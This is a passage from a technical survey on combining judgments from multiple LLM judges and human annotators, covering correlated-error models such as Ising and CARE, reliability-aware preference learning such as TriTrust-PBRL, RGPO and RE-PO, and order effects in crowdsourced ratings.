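The first two terms are constants. If the couplings are the same for both labels, the pair terms cancel, leaving a weighted vote in which a yes from judge j adds h_j(1) − h_j(0). The couplings still matter because they change which weights fit the judges' behaviour.

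For example, suppose two judges are each 70% accurate on both labels. They are both right on 60% of items, both wrong on 20%, and disagree on the other 20%. An Ising model fits this pattern with a shared coupling of about 2.5. If both judges vote yes, the odds in favour of yes are 3 to 1 (0.6/0.2), compared with 5.4 to 1 if their errors were independent, so each judge's weight falls from 1.69 to 1.10. Suppose a third judge, who is independent and 80% accurate, votes no. Dawid–Skene with the correct accuracies would then give odds of 1.36 to 1 in favour of yes, while the Ising model gives 1.33 to 1 in favour of no.

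The verdict changes because the third judge isn't coupled to the other two. If all the judges were equally accurate on both labels and every pair had the same coupling, the corrected weights would be equal too. If the labels were also equally common, the Ising model would choose the majority label, but with less confidence.

Couplings that depend on the label add the pair terms back. They are useful when one kind of item triggers a habit that judges share, such as refusing or hallucinating in the same way, because whether two judges agree is then evidence about the label.

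### Correct accuracies, wrong answer

An example in the paper's appendix has three judges and equally common labels. Judges 1 and 3 have a strong positive coupling (4.5), and judge 2 has negative couplings with both of them (−2.7 with judge 1 and −4.8 with judge 3). The couplings are the same for both labels. The judges vote yes at these rates:

| True label | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
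| Yes | 28.0% | 38.3% | 25.5% |
| No | 91.5% | 2.8% | 98.0% |

Suppose judge 1 votes no and judges 2 and 3 vote yes. A method that assumes independence multiplies the evidence from each vote. Judge 1's no vote favours a yes label by 8.5 to 1, because this judge usually votes yes when the label is no. Judge 2's yes vote favours a yes label by 13.8 to 1, and judge 3's yes vote favours a no label by 3.8 to 1. Together, the three votes give a 96.8% probability that the label is yes.

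The correct probability that the label is yes is 3.8%. Judges 2 and 3 very rarely vote yes together, and this pattern of votes has a probability of 0.48% when the label is no but only 0.02% when it is yes. The method that assumes independence gets the probability wrong even though it uses each judge's true error rates.

The example is extreme because judges 1 and 3 are usually wrong and the pattern occurs on only one item in 400. Over all eight possible patterns, the correct rule is right on 86.2% of items and the rule that assumes independence on 83.8%. Ignoring dependence therefore lowers overall accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, much less than one would expect from this pattern alone.

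### When agreement reveals the label

Suppose two judges each vote yes half the time, whatever the true label, so neither vote is informative alone. If they agree on 90% of items whose true label is yes and 50% of items whose true label is no, their agreement favours yes by 1.8 to 1 and their disagreement favours no by 5 to 1.

The paper's first theorem extends this idea to a panel of any size. When an item's true label is no, the couplings are weak and a large panel splits about evenly. When it is yes, the couplings are strong and the panel leans heavily toward yes or no, with equal probability. A rule based on how lopsided the vote is, regardless of direction, therefore makes fewer errors as the panel grows. A rule that assumes independence can do no better than always choosing the more common label, however many judges vote.

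In the second theorem, every judge is better than chance. The settings of one of the paper's simulations illustrate it. When the label is no, about 84% of a large panel votes no. When the label is yes, about 98% of the panel votes yes in 95% of cases, but in the other 5% a shared error leads about 98% to vote no. A rule that assumes independence treats this near-unanimous vote as overwhelming evidence for no and gives the wrong verdict. The best rule chooses yes, because the vote on a true no item would be closer to 84% no. Since 70% of items in the simulation are yes items, assuming independence makes about 3.7% of all verdicts wrong, however many judges vote.

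Both theorems assume that the developer already knows the probabilities. In the first theorem's setting, a developer with only unlabelled votes could distinguish two kinds of item, those with lopsided votes and those with evenly split votes, but could not tell for which kind the correct answer is yes. Assuming that judges are usually right would not help identify which kind, because each judge is right exactly half the time. Balasubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved similar results for the algorithm that estimates the model from data.

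### Fitting the model without labels

That algorithm is a version of expectation–maximisation (EM), which Dawid–Skene also uses. The difficulty is computing Z, a sum over every possible vote pattern. The researchers avoid it with a pseudo-likelihood, which replaces the joint probability of the votes with the product of each judge's probability given everyone else's votes. Re-estimating the parameters then means fitting weighted logistic regressions that each predict one judge's vote from the others. An exact sum would have been feasible with six judges, who can produce only 64 patterns, but 32 judges could produce 4.3 billion.

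The number of parameters is a more basic limit. For six judges, Dawid–Skene has 13 unknowns, the Ising model with shared couplings has 28, and the version with label-dependent couplings has 43. Unlabelled votes provide 63 independent pattern frequencies from which to estimate them. If the judges' errors could depend on one another in any way, there would be 127 unknowns. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) examines that unrestricted case and concludes that the data can only narrow the range of possible answers.

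The Ising model avoids this by allowing only pairwise couplings, but it still needs enough judges. The three judges in the example provide seven frequencies, while the model with shared couplings has ten unknowns, so no amount of unlabelled data could recover its parameters.

### Six judges on three tasks

The judges in the experiments were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1. They decided whether a passage answered a question, whether an online comment was toxic, and whether a news summary was good. About half of the summaries contained planted factual errors. The training items had no labels. The accuracies below are averages over 20 random trials.

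| Task | Training items | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Ising, shared couplings | Ising, label-dependent couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2,500 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Toxicity | 3,000 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Summaries | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The weighted vote used weights that EM estimated under the assumption of independence. Both Ising models beat it on every task, even with fewer judges or less data, above a modest minimum of each. The result for summaries is the least certain because that dataset has only 1,100 items, leaving about 100 for testing in each trial.

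On relevance, the version with shared couplings achieves six of the eight points gained over weighted voting. Its final rule is also a weighted vote, so the improvement must come from better weights or from a different threshold for saying yes. The published comparison does not separate these explanations, but if most of the judges were too ready to call a passage relevant, just requiring more yes votes might have achieved much of the gain.

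The researchers also tuned the method's settings by hand "for best performance". If they judged performance by the known labels, the tuning gave the method some information about those labels.

### CARE and hidden confounders

Pairwise couplings show which judges vote together, but not why. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the correlation to hidden confounders, such as a shared preference for long answers or a particular style. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a weak hidden confounder produces almost the same votes as an Ising model in which the coupling between two judges is the product of their sensitivities to that confounder. Modeling one confounder that affects six judges then requires six sensitivities instead of 15 couplings.

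CARE starts with the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. An entry of the inverse is zero when two judges' scores are unrelated once all the other scores are known. CARE splits the inverse into a sparse part, which represents direct links between a few pairs of judges, and a low-rank part, which represents factors that affect many judges at once. These factors are true quality and the confounders.

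For numerical ratings, CARE-SVD treats the strongest shared factor as quality and weights the judges accordingly. For yes-or-no labels and preferences, CARE-Tensor uses the sparse part to divide the judges into three groups with no strong direct links between groups. It then extends the three-annotator method to two hidden variables, quality and a confounder, using the average product of scores from all three groups to recover the average scores for each combination of the two.

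CARE-SVD relies on the assumption that quality causes more of the shared variation than any confounder. If the judges respond more consistently to length than to quality, its quality scores will measure length. The Spectral Meta-Learner has the same weakness when a small but consistent minority dominates the covariance matrix. CARE can instead use a small set of human ratings to identify which factor represents quality.

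Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 datasets with 11 to 20 small language models as judges. On all six rating datasets, CARE-SVD had a lower average error than the four baselines. The largest reduction was 26.8% on UltraFeedback, relative to majority voting, which is a crude way to combine numerical ratings. The reduction relative to the best baseline on that dataset was 8.4%.

On the six classification and preference datasets, CARE-Tensor beat every baseline on five and came within half a percentage point of the best on the sixth. It predicted which summary people preferred with 81.4% accuracy, compared with 71.8% for the best baseline and 70.5% for Dawid–Skene. On toxicity, CARE-Tensor scored 74.9% and CARE-SVD 77.8%, compared with 73.5% for Dawid–Skene. CARE-SVD was less reliable on preferences, and on one dataset its accuracy was 54.3%, compared with 62.6% for majority voting.

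There is also some direct evidence that CARE reduces the effect of irrelevant features. In an existing dataset where GPT-4 had added fake citations to answers, the citations changed CARE-SVD's scores by an average of 0.23 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.33 for simple averaging. Some attacks on the judges replaced the answer with a meaningless fragment. When the fragment was a lone semicolon, majority voting accepted it as correct 44% of the time, while CARE-Tensor never accepted it.

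CARE's settings were chosen on a validation set containing 15% of the data, so these results are not entirely label-free. For a dataset of 5,000 items, that is 750 known answers, enough to measure each judge's accuracy to within about two percentage points and pick a good judge. The main results do not compare CARE with any individual judge.

### Why the nine-judge study found so little

Kohli reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about aggregation. In the nine-judge study, the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

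| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy-weighted vote | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Correlation-based weights | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

The two stable alternatives to majority voting, Dawid–Skene and accuracy weighting, don't model dependence between judges. Balasubramanian and colleagues would predict that they fail, so their failure isn't evidence against Ising models. Kohli argues that CARE faces the same limit but did not test it.

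The accuracy-weighted vote was also a weak test. On MNLI, the judges' accuracies ranged from 64.4% to 71.8%. If votes are weighted in proportion to accuracy, four votes from the worst judges (4 × 0.644 = 2.58) outweigh three from the best (3 × 0.718 = 2.15), and five from the worst outweigh four from the best. The weights could therefore do little except break ties, which occurred on 11 of the 1,000 items.

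Only the correlation-based weights used information about shared errors. They beat majority voting on three datasets and closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench, but lost 2.5 points on AlphaNLI. Kohli calls them unstable for this reason. They also relied on known answers, which the Ising models are meant not to need.

The effective number of votes describes a simple average, so it doesn't support Kohli's broader argument that no choice of weights can get a third vote from a panel with about two effective votes. Suppose judge A's score is the true quality plus a bonus for length, and judge B's is the true quality plus twice that bonus. Their errors are perfectly correlated, so they count as one effective vote. But doubling A's score and subtracting B's gives the true quality exactly.

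In other cases, the pessimistic conclusion is right. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models correlated errors by giving each judge a hidden score that is partly shared by all judges. A judge errs when its score falls below a threshold. Suppose every judge errs on 30% of items, the hidden scores have a correlation of 0.5, the two labels are equally common, and errors are equally likely in both directions. Even with unlimited judges, the majority vote would be wrong on about 23% of items, and no other way of combining the votes could do better.

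A and B respond to length by different amounts, while the judges in the second case all respond to the common factor in the same way. Aggregation can correct a shared error only if the error leaves a recognisable pattern, such as different effects on different judges or an unusually lopsided vote. If it leaves no such pattern, even external reference measurements may not be enough. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) uses such measurements to separate quality from one shared bias, but finds that its estimator misattributes any further correlation that affects all judges equally.

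Kohli's panel probably falls in between. Some pairs of judges shared far more errors than others, and the correlation-based weights helped slightly on most datasets.

Balasubramanian and colleagues compare their models with other ways of voting, while Kohli compares panels with hypothetical independent judges and with the best single judge. The Ising paper doesn't report the accuracy of any single judge. Its label-dependent model beat majority voting by 8 to 10 points, and the best judge's largest lead over majority voting in Kohli's study was 6.5 points. The Ising model might therefore beat the best judge as well, but the judges and tasks were too different for this comparison to be strong evidence.

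The evidence so far suggests that modelling dependence can improve on ordinary voting when there are several thousand items with yes-or-no answers, but nobody has shown that it beats choosing one good judge.

### A decisive test

The clearest test would run every method on the same votes. AlphaNLI and RewardBench are suitable because each item has two possible answers and Kohli has collected nine judges' votes on 1,000 items from each dataset. More items would help, since a label-dependent Ising model of nine judges has 91 unknowns. The researchers would have to fix all settings without looking at the test labels, and use separate labelled items to choose the best single judge.

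The test should also include a model trained on known answers to predict the label from the nine votes and their pairwise products. Its accuracy would estimate how much information the votes contain about the label, and would be a more realistic target than the accuracy of imaginary independent judges. If the trained model could not beat the best judge, the votes would probably contain too little extra information for any unsupervised method to succeed. If it did much better than the Ising model, the problem would be in estimating the parameters without labels.

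### Human annotators who label few items

Neither Balasubramanian and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested their methods with human annotators as the judges. Moving from a few language models to a crowd would be difficult because each person labels only a small part of the dataset. A crowd of 100 needs a coupling for each of its 4,950 pairs. If three random people label each of 1,000 items, both people in a pair label the same item only 0.6 times on average.

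Missing votes cause another problem for the Ising model. Dawid–Skene can leave out an annotator who didn't label an item. In an Ising model, each vote depends on the others, so an exact calculation has to sum over every combination of answers the missing annotators could have given, which is 2⁹⁷ combinations when 97 of 100 votes are missing.

The method is more practical for a small team of experts who all label the same large set of items. For a crowd, a developer could estimate couplings between groups, such as people who received the same training, instead of between individuals.

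Hidden-factor models are easier to adapt. A model with one factor needs 100 sensitivities instead of 4,950 couplings, and the votes are independent once the label and the factor are fixed, so missing votes can be left out of the calculation. But CARE currently needs nearly complete data to estimate the covariance matrix. Zhao and colleagues excluded any language model with more than 10% of its scores missing or out of range, a rule that would exclude almost everyone in a typical crowd.

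## Learning the reward and annotator reliability together in TriTrust-PBRL and RGPO

In a large crowd, two annotators may never judge the same item, so their answers can't be compared directly. A shared reward still allows an indirect comparison. Suppose three annotators judge different clips of a walking robot, and the reward for a clip is w times the robot's speed, with w unknown. The first annotator compares clips at speeds 1 and 2 and prefers the faster. The second compares speeds 3 and 5 and also prefers the faster. The third compares speeds 2.5 and 4 and prefers the slower. A positive w explains the first two choices and makes the third look like a mistake.

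Real reward models are neural networks that score behaviour on many learned features. They can be used to check annotators against each other only to the extent that what the network learns from one annotator's items generalizes to another's.

### Trust that can turn negative

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, build a method on this idea called TriTrust-PBRL (PBRL stands for preference-based reinforcement learning). Each annotator k has a trust value α_k, and the probability that they prefer clip A to clip B is

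P(A preferred to B) = σ(α_k ΔR), where ΔR = R(A) − R(B).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a separate rationality coefficient for each annotator, except that the coefficient (the trust value) can be negative. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, an annotator with a trust value of 2 picks A 88% of the time, one with 0 picks it 50% of the time, and one with −2 picks it 12% of the time. The last annotator is as informative as the first if the model reverses their answers.

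The method learns the reward and the trust values together by gradient descent. With the reward held fixed, each step changes α_k in proportion to

Σ (y − σ(α_k ΔR)) ΔR,

where y is 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 if they chose B. The bracket is the difference between what the annotator did and what the model expected. At α = 0 and ΔR = 1, the model expects A half the time, so a choice of A raises trust and a choice of B lowers it. If someone who answers at random has a trust value of 1, the model expects them to pick A 73% of the time. They do so only 50% of the time, and the shortfall pulls their trust back towards zero. Someone who usually picks the worse clip pulls their trust below zero.

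Trust also determines how each label changes the reward. A label from an annotator with negative trust moves the reward in the opposite direction, and a label from an annotator with zero trust has no effect.

### Two rewards that fit equally well

The likelihood depends only on the product α_k ΔR, and (−α_k)(−ΔR) = α_k ΔR, so flipping the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves the predicted choices unchanged. If three annotators correctly prefer faster clips and one prefers slower ones, the model can fit their labels equally well by treating slower clips as better, the three as always wrong, and the one as right. More labels of the same kind can't show which explanation is correct, and an agent trained on the reversed reward would learn to do the opposite of what the developer wanted.

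TriTrust-PBRL depends on how training starts. Every clip begins with a reward of zero, and every annotator begins with the same small positive trust, which the method rescales so that the largest trust value is 1. The first step is therefore an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit that counts everyone equally, so the larger group, reliable or hostile, sets the direction of the reward. Annotators who agree with that direction then gain trust, which reinforces it. This works only if reliable annotators outnumber hostile ones. Hosseini and colleagues call this a reliable majority, but it need not be a majority of all annotators, because random answers roughly cancel out.

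The test used simulated preferences with a known reward. Each of four annotators compared 256 pairs of clips that no other annotator saw. The table gives the share of 200 runs in which the learned reward pointed in the same direction as the known reward.

| Annotators | Rewards start at zero | Large random starting rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 hostile | 100% | 36% |
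| 1 reliable, 3 hostile | 0% | 62.5% |

Large random starting rewards give the reward a direction before any labels arrive, and the trust values then adapt to that direction. Smaller random starting rewards did little harm. The researchers also tried every mixture of reliable, random and hostile annotators in a crowd of ten. With starting rewards of zero, the method found the right direction in about 99% of runs when reliable annotators outnumbered hostile ones, and in about half when the two groups were equal.

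Hosseini and colleagues prove that the data determine the reward and trust values, up to the reversal and a constant added to all rewards, but the proof requires annotators to be linked by comparisons they have in common. The annotators in these experiments have no comparisons in common, so the proof doesn't cover them. If one annotator saw only walking clips and another only swimming clips, a flexible network could reverse the reward for swimming and the second annotator's trust without affecting anything else. Shared features make this less likely but don't rule it out.

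### Robots with one hostile teacher

The main experiments train simulated robots to sweep an object into a hole, open a door, or run as a "cheetah". Three of the four simulated annotators have a coefficient of 1. The fourth has −1 in the hostile condition and 0 in the random one. The baselines are PEBBLE, a standard algorithm that treats all labels equally, and RIME and MCP, which try to limit the damage from bad labels. An agent trained on the true reward shows what is achievable.

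With a hostile annotator, TriTrust-PBRL reached about 85% success on the sweeping task, compared with 100% for the agent that had the true reward. RIME reached roughly half of TriTrust-PBRL's rate, and the other two baselines stayed near zero. On the cheetah task, TriTrust-PBRL earned a return of about 800, compared with 570 for the best baseline. TriTrust-PBRL also kept a high success rate at opening the door, while PEBBLE's fell sharply. When the fourth annotator answered at random instead, every method learned the sweeping task, and the gaps between methods were smaller on both the sweeping and cheetah tasks.

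On a fourth task, a walking robot, the researchers varied the makeup of a group of five annotators and the number of comparisons. With 500 comparisons, a group of two reliable annotators, two random ones and one hostile one produced a return of 533. Replacing the hostile annotator with a third random one lowered the return to 263. Hostile annotators were more useful than random ones in three of four such replacements, and the average difference across all four was 98 points. This advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

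These comparisons somewhat favour TriTrust-PBRL because the three baselines have no information about who gave which label. A fairer baseline, tested only on the walking task, gives each annotator a fixed probability of reporting the reverse of what the reward implies, much as Dawid–Skene would. It levelled off at about 850 and later fell to around 700, while TriTrust-PBRL held at about 950. TriTrust-PBRL also uses an extra weight that reduces the influence of low-trust annotators. Without that weight, it levelled off at about 550, so the likelihood alone doesn't explain its lead.

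Real annotators who consistently prefer worse behaviour are probably rare, but someone who misreads which button means "better" would look like one, and so could someone with different values. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing a dissenter's answers could override a legitimate preference. Crowd-PrefRL tries to address this problem by looking for minority groups.

### RGPO and contested comparisons

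Many developers train language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of using a separate reward model. DPO trains the model to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. The implicit reward for an answer is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability at the start of DPO training.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) introduces Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which adds annotator reliability to this kind of training. Unlike TriTrust-PBRL, RGPO estimates reliability entirely before training begins, so it doesn't use the reward to judge annotators and needs several labels for most comparisons.

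RGPO infers the consensus preferences by running the Dawid–Skene EM loop with three possible answers: A is better, B is better, or they tie. An annotator's reliability is their probability of answering correctly, averaged over the three possible true answers. RGPO discards comparisons whose most probable answer is a tie.

It then scales each remaining training update by how well the annotators agree. Leaving out votes for a tie, let p be the reliability-weighted share of votes for A. The agreement score and the weight are

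s = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), and weight = ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1).

The score is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. With λ = 1, the default, and four equally reliable annotators, a 4–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88, a 3–1 vote 0.59 and a 2–2 vote 0.50. A 3–1 vote is weighted much more like an even split than a unanimous vote. If the annotators were independent and 70% accurate, a 3–1 vote would still favour the majority's choice by 5.4 to 1.

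Huang and colleagues used two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. The other, a version of HelpSteer2, keeps individual ratings for 11,824 pairs but not the raters' identities, so the researchers treated each position in the list of ratings as one person. They added RGPO to DPO and two related training methods, using two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, for 12 combinations of dataset, method and model. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers against GPT-4's, the length-adjusted win rate rose in all 12, typically by two to three percentage points. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user queries, the win rate rose in ten.

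RGPO's largest gains came with SimPO, a training method that had made both models worse on HelpSteer2. One model fell from 30.3% to 28.6% with SimPO alone but reached 40.3% with RGPO. The other fell from 49.1% to 31.0% with SimPO alone, and RGPO raised it only to 38.5%.

Reliability estimation seems to matter more than agreement weighting in RGPO. With DPO on MultiPref, the adjusted win rate was 35.6% without RGPO, 35.8% with the weighting alone, 37.5% with the estimation alone and 38.3% with both.

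But estimating reliability also changes which comparisons the model is trained on. On MultiPref, it raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%, which removed about a fifth of the comparisons that ordinary voting would have kept. Huang and colleagues tested a filter based on annotators' stated confidence, which did worse than RGPO but removed only 4% of the individual labels. A better control would drop as many comparisons as RGPO does, starting with the most contested, without estimating anyone's reliability. This control is important because RGPO improved results on HelpSteer2 without annotator identities.

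### When each comparison has one label

RE-PO, which Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, designed for language models, is closer to TriTrust-PBRL because it checks each label against the model's own prediction. If the model gives probability p to the recorded preference and the annotator is right with probability r, the probability that the label is correct is

w = pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

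For a label the model considers unlikely (p = 0.2), w is 0.69 if the annotator is 90% reliable and 0.27 if they are 60% reliable. Training then uses the label with weight w and its reverse with weight 1 − w, and the annotator's estimated reliability moves towards the average w of their labels. The method needs only one label per comparison. RE-PO uses the same r for all of an annotator's labels, however close the two answers are. In TriTrust-PBRL, by contrast, a trusted annotator is more likely to pick the better clip when the clips' rewards differ more.

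On MultiPref, adding RE-PO to DPO raised Llama 3's length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1%, and a Mistral model's from 28.8% to 31.8%. Cao and colleagues did not compare this with a version that gives all annotators the same reliability, so these results don't show how much estimating each annotator's reliability separately contributed. On another dataset, which had no annotator identities, they treated every label as coming from one person, and RE-PO still raised Mistral's win rate from 28.5% to 35.5%. The gain was only two to three points with other starting values for reliability, and the published setting scored best on this same benchmark.

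Evidence also comes from real crowds labelling items with known answers. In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to classify text while learning one expertise value per annotator. They assumed that an annotator either answers as the language model would or guesses at random. Their method beat every applicable alternative, including Dawid–Skene where items had several labels, in all 12 tests on three crowdsourced datasets. Its average lead over the best alternative was 2.9 points. However, they built each crowd from the annotators who agreed most and least with the correct answers. An ordinary crowd has more annotators of middling accuracy, so the benefit there may be smaller.

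### Expertise that depends on the item

A single trust value per annotator describes specialists poorly. For example, an annotator might be excellent at judging slow walking, with a coefficient of 3, but weak on fast running, with a coefficient of 0.3. When the rewards differ by 1, they choose correctly 95% of the time for walking and 57% for running. If they see equal numbers of both, the best single coefficient is about 1.2, which gives too little weight to their judgments of walking and too much to their judgments of running.

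Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, make the coefficient depend on both the annotator and the comparison. Each of their four simulated teachers is most expert on one kind of comparison, and the coefficient falls off from that peak along a bell curve. They trained agents on two tasks with PEBBLE, choosing the teacher for each comparison either at random or by expertise. Choosing the most expert teacher raised the average return from 259 to 890 for a walking robot and from 396 to 756 for balancing a pole, though the pole results varied a lot across the five runs.

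Some comparisons had no good judge because they paired clips from different teachers' specialities. Asking about similar clips avoids this problem, and it raised the walking return further, to 950. On the pole task it lowered the return to 580, possibly because near-identical clips reveal little about the reward. The algorithm was given each teacher's true expertise, so the experiment measures how much knowing it helps but doesn't test a way to estimate it. Daniels-Koch and Freedman report that their early attempts to estimate expertise suggested the problem is hard.

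Czempin and colleagues (2025) addressed that problem in *Improving Reward Learning by Estimating Annotator Expertise*. As Hosseini and colleagues describe it, the method learns a neural reward and a coefficient for each annotator that can vary with the situation. It works from preferences already collected, doesn't allow negative expertise, and uses a small set of trusted data to choose which version of the model to keep.

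Without these two restrictions, trust could take any value on any item. The model could then treat every surprising label as an annotator error, and the labels would no longer constrain the reward. The reversal problem could also arise separately for each kind of item. A less flexible option than letting trust vary by item is to give each annotator one trust value per broad type of task, as REALM does in its multi-task version. The statistical survey of RLHF by Liu and colleagues describes another, which predicts reliability from information about annotators such as their background. Either way, pooling data can help estimate the reliability of annotators with few labels only if the chosen categories predict their mistakes.

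### A bias that most annotators share

All these models assume that annotators err independently once the reward (or, in RGPO, the true preference) is known. A bias shared by most annotators breaks this assumption, and the model can fit their agreement most easily by including the bias in the learned reward.

Suppose seven of ten annotators try to pick the longer answer, three try to pick the better one, and each succeeds 90% of the time. If the longer answer is also the better one in 80% of comparisons, the seven pick the better answer 74% of the time and the three 90%. But when the longer answer is worse, it still gets 66% of the votes, so a reward model that starts by weighting everyone equally learns to favour length. Measured against that reward, the seven look 90% accurate and the three 74%. Reliability estimation then gives the seven more weight, which makes the bias toward length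 worse.

This is harder to detect than a reversed reward because no annotator's trust turns negative and all ten appear reasonably good. Length explains the labels better than quality does, since it accurately predicts the labels of seven annotators instead of three. Collecting more labels from the same crowd therefore only makes the model more confident in the wrong reward.

The most direct evidence of this failure is the simulation with one reliable and three hostile annotators, where the method never found the right reward in 200 runs that started from zero. In the simulation with ten annotators, the trust values swapped once most annotators were hostile, so the reliable ones got negative trust. On the walking task, extra comparisons didn't bring the usual improvement when hostile feedback dominated. These hostile annotators opposed the true reward everywhere, while a preference for length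 conflicts with it only sometimes. The simulations therefore confirm the mechanism but don't show how much damage a partial bias would do.

The REALM experiments included systematic errors, but each simulated annotator had a different pattern of mistakes, so the errors didn't reinforce one another as a shared bias would. With RE-PO, the bias could also come from the language model. Cao and colleagues warn that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to incorrect labels. They saw no sign of this in their experiments, which started from models that already followed instructions well.

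The benchmarks for RGPO and RE-PO could miss a bias that annotators share, because a language model judges which answers are better. If the judge has the same bias, a model that learns it will score higher. AlpacaEval 2 can adjust for answer length, but this adjustment would not catch a shared preference for a confident tone. In one of RGPO's 12 combinations, the raw win rate rose by 16 points but the length-adjusted rate rose by only 7, which suggests that longer answers accounted for much of the gain. In seven of the others, the adjusted gain was larger than the raw gain, so length doesn't explain RGPO's results in general.

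A few comparisons with known answers would expose a reversed reward, since it gets nearly all of them wrong. Hosseini and colleagues leave this external check to future work. A partial bias is harder to find. In the example about length, ten randomly chosen gold comparisons have an 11% chance of including none where the longer answer is worse. A developer who suspects a preference for length can choose such comparisons deliberately, but only random checks protect against a bias nobody has thought of.

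## How one judgment affects the next in crowdsourced ratings

The methods for estimating reliability described so far don't account for the order in which an annotator judges items. But earlier items and answers affect how people judge later ones. A mediocre answer can look good right after a terrible one, and someone who has just answered "yes" four times may start to expect a "no".

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked in existing data for signs that one judgment affects the next. In a contrast effect, an annotator judges an item more harshly after a good one and more leniently after a bad one. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that even short runs should look balanced, so an annotator who expects half the answers to be "true" leans towards "true" after a few "false" ones. Earlier research had found this among loan officers, asylum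 judges and baseball umpires. Anchoring has the opposite effect, because the annotator starts from the previous score and can adjust it too little.

### A regression on the previous label

Mathur and colleagues predicted each label from the annotator's previous label and the expert answer:

Y_t = b₀ + b₁Y_{t−1} + b₂G_t + noise.

Y_t is the annotator's label for item t, Y_{t−1} is their label for the previous item, and G_t is the expert answer for item t. If annotators respond only to the current item, b₁ is zero. A negative b₁ suggests contrast or the gambler's fallacy, and a positive one suggests anchoring.

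For yes-or-no tasks, they used logistic regression, in which the same sum (without the noise) gives the log-odds of a "true" answer. They also controlled for how often each worker answered "true" on other items, because a worker who says "true" to almost everything would otherwise seem to be repeating the previous answer.

The sign of b₁ doesn't identify the cause. Contrast and the gambler's fallacy give b₁ the same sign, and a slow change in a worker's standards would make neighbouring scores alike even without anchoring. Opposite effects can also cancel out, so a b₁ near zero doesn't prove that order is harmless.

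### Four tasks

In the textual entailment task, workers decided whether one sentence followed from another. In the event-order task, they decided which of two events happened first. They also scored headlines for six emotions and for positivity, and rated English translations of Spanish news on a 100-point slider.

| Task | Workers | b₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Textual entailment | At least 60% accurate | −0.169 |
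| Event order | At least 60% accurate | −0.567 |
| Emotion in headlines | Scores correlated above 0.5 with experts' | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Translation quality | Good, by built-in quality checks | 0.030 |
| Translation quality | Rejected for poor quality | 0.192 |

The event-order effect is large. Suppose a worker has a 50% chance of giving an item a particular answer when their previous answer was the opposite one. If their previous answer was the same, that chance falls to 36% for event order (b₁ = −0.567), but only to 46% for textual entailment.

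The event-order result depends on which workers the analysis includes. For all workers, b₁ is +0.198 in the published table and not significant, although the text describes it as negative. Some workers gave the same answer to every item, which tends to raise b₁. When they were excluded, b₁ was −0.511.

The effect on translation ratings was much smaller and went the other way. Among good workers, a previous score one standard deviation higher raised the next score by only 0.03 standard deviations. This effect faded from 0.044 in the first third of each 100-item batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because workers were still settling on how to use the scale at the start. It did not fade among rejected workers.

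Annotators can become more repetitive over time. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators who labelled the sentiment of texts in Setswana. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches.

The emotion scores for headlines showed no clear effect of one judgment on the next. Mathur and colleagues suggest that this is because workers gave six other scores between one score for an emotion and the next score for the same emotion. The dataset may also have been too small, with only 1,000 scores per emotion.

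### When everyone sees the same order

Averaging several workers' scores should remove these effects if the effects vary from worker to worker. In the translation data they didn't vary enough, because everyone who rated a batch saw it in the same order. Mathur and colleagues compared the scores of translations that followed a good translation with those that followed a bad one. The gap was 0.18 standard deviations with one worker per translation, and still 0.12 after averaging 15 workers' scores.

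Because all 15 workers rated the translations in the same order, the effect of each judgment on the next also made their errors correlated. If a bad translation lowers one worker's next score, it tends to lower the others' next scores too, so averaging the scores does not remove the error.

The gap is larger than expected from b₁ = 0.030. The averages of the top and bottom thirds of a bell curve differ by about 2.2 standard deviations, which would give a gap of only 0.07. Some of the excess could be chance, since this comparison doesn't adjust for the quality of the current translation, and translations that followed good ones may have been slightly better. The regression may also understate the effect because it used the average score from workers who had seen the same order instead of expert scores, so an error they all shared would have shifted the "correct" score too.

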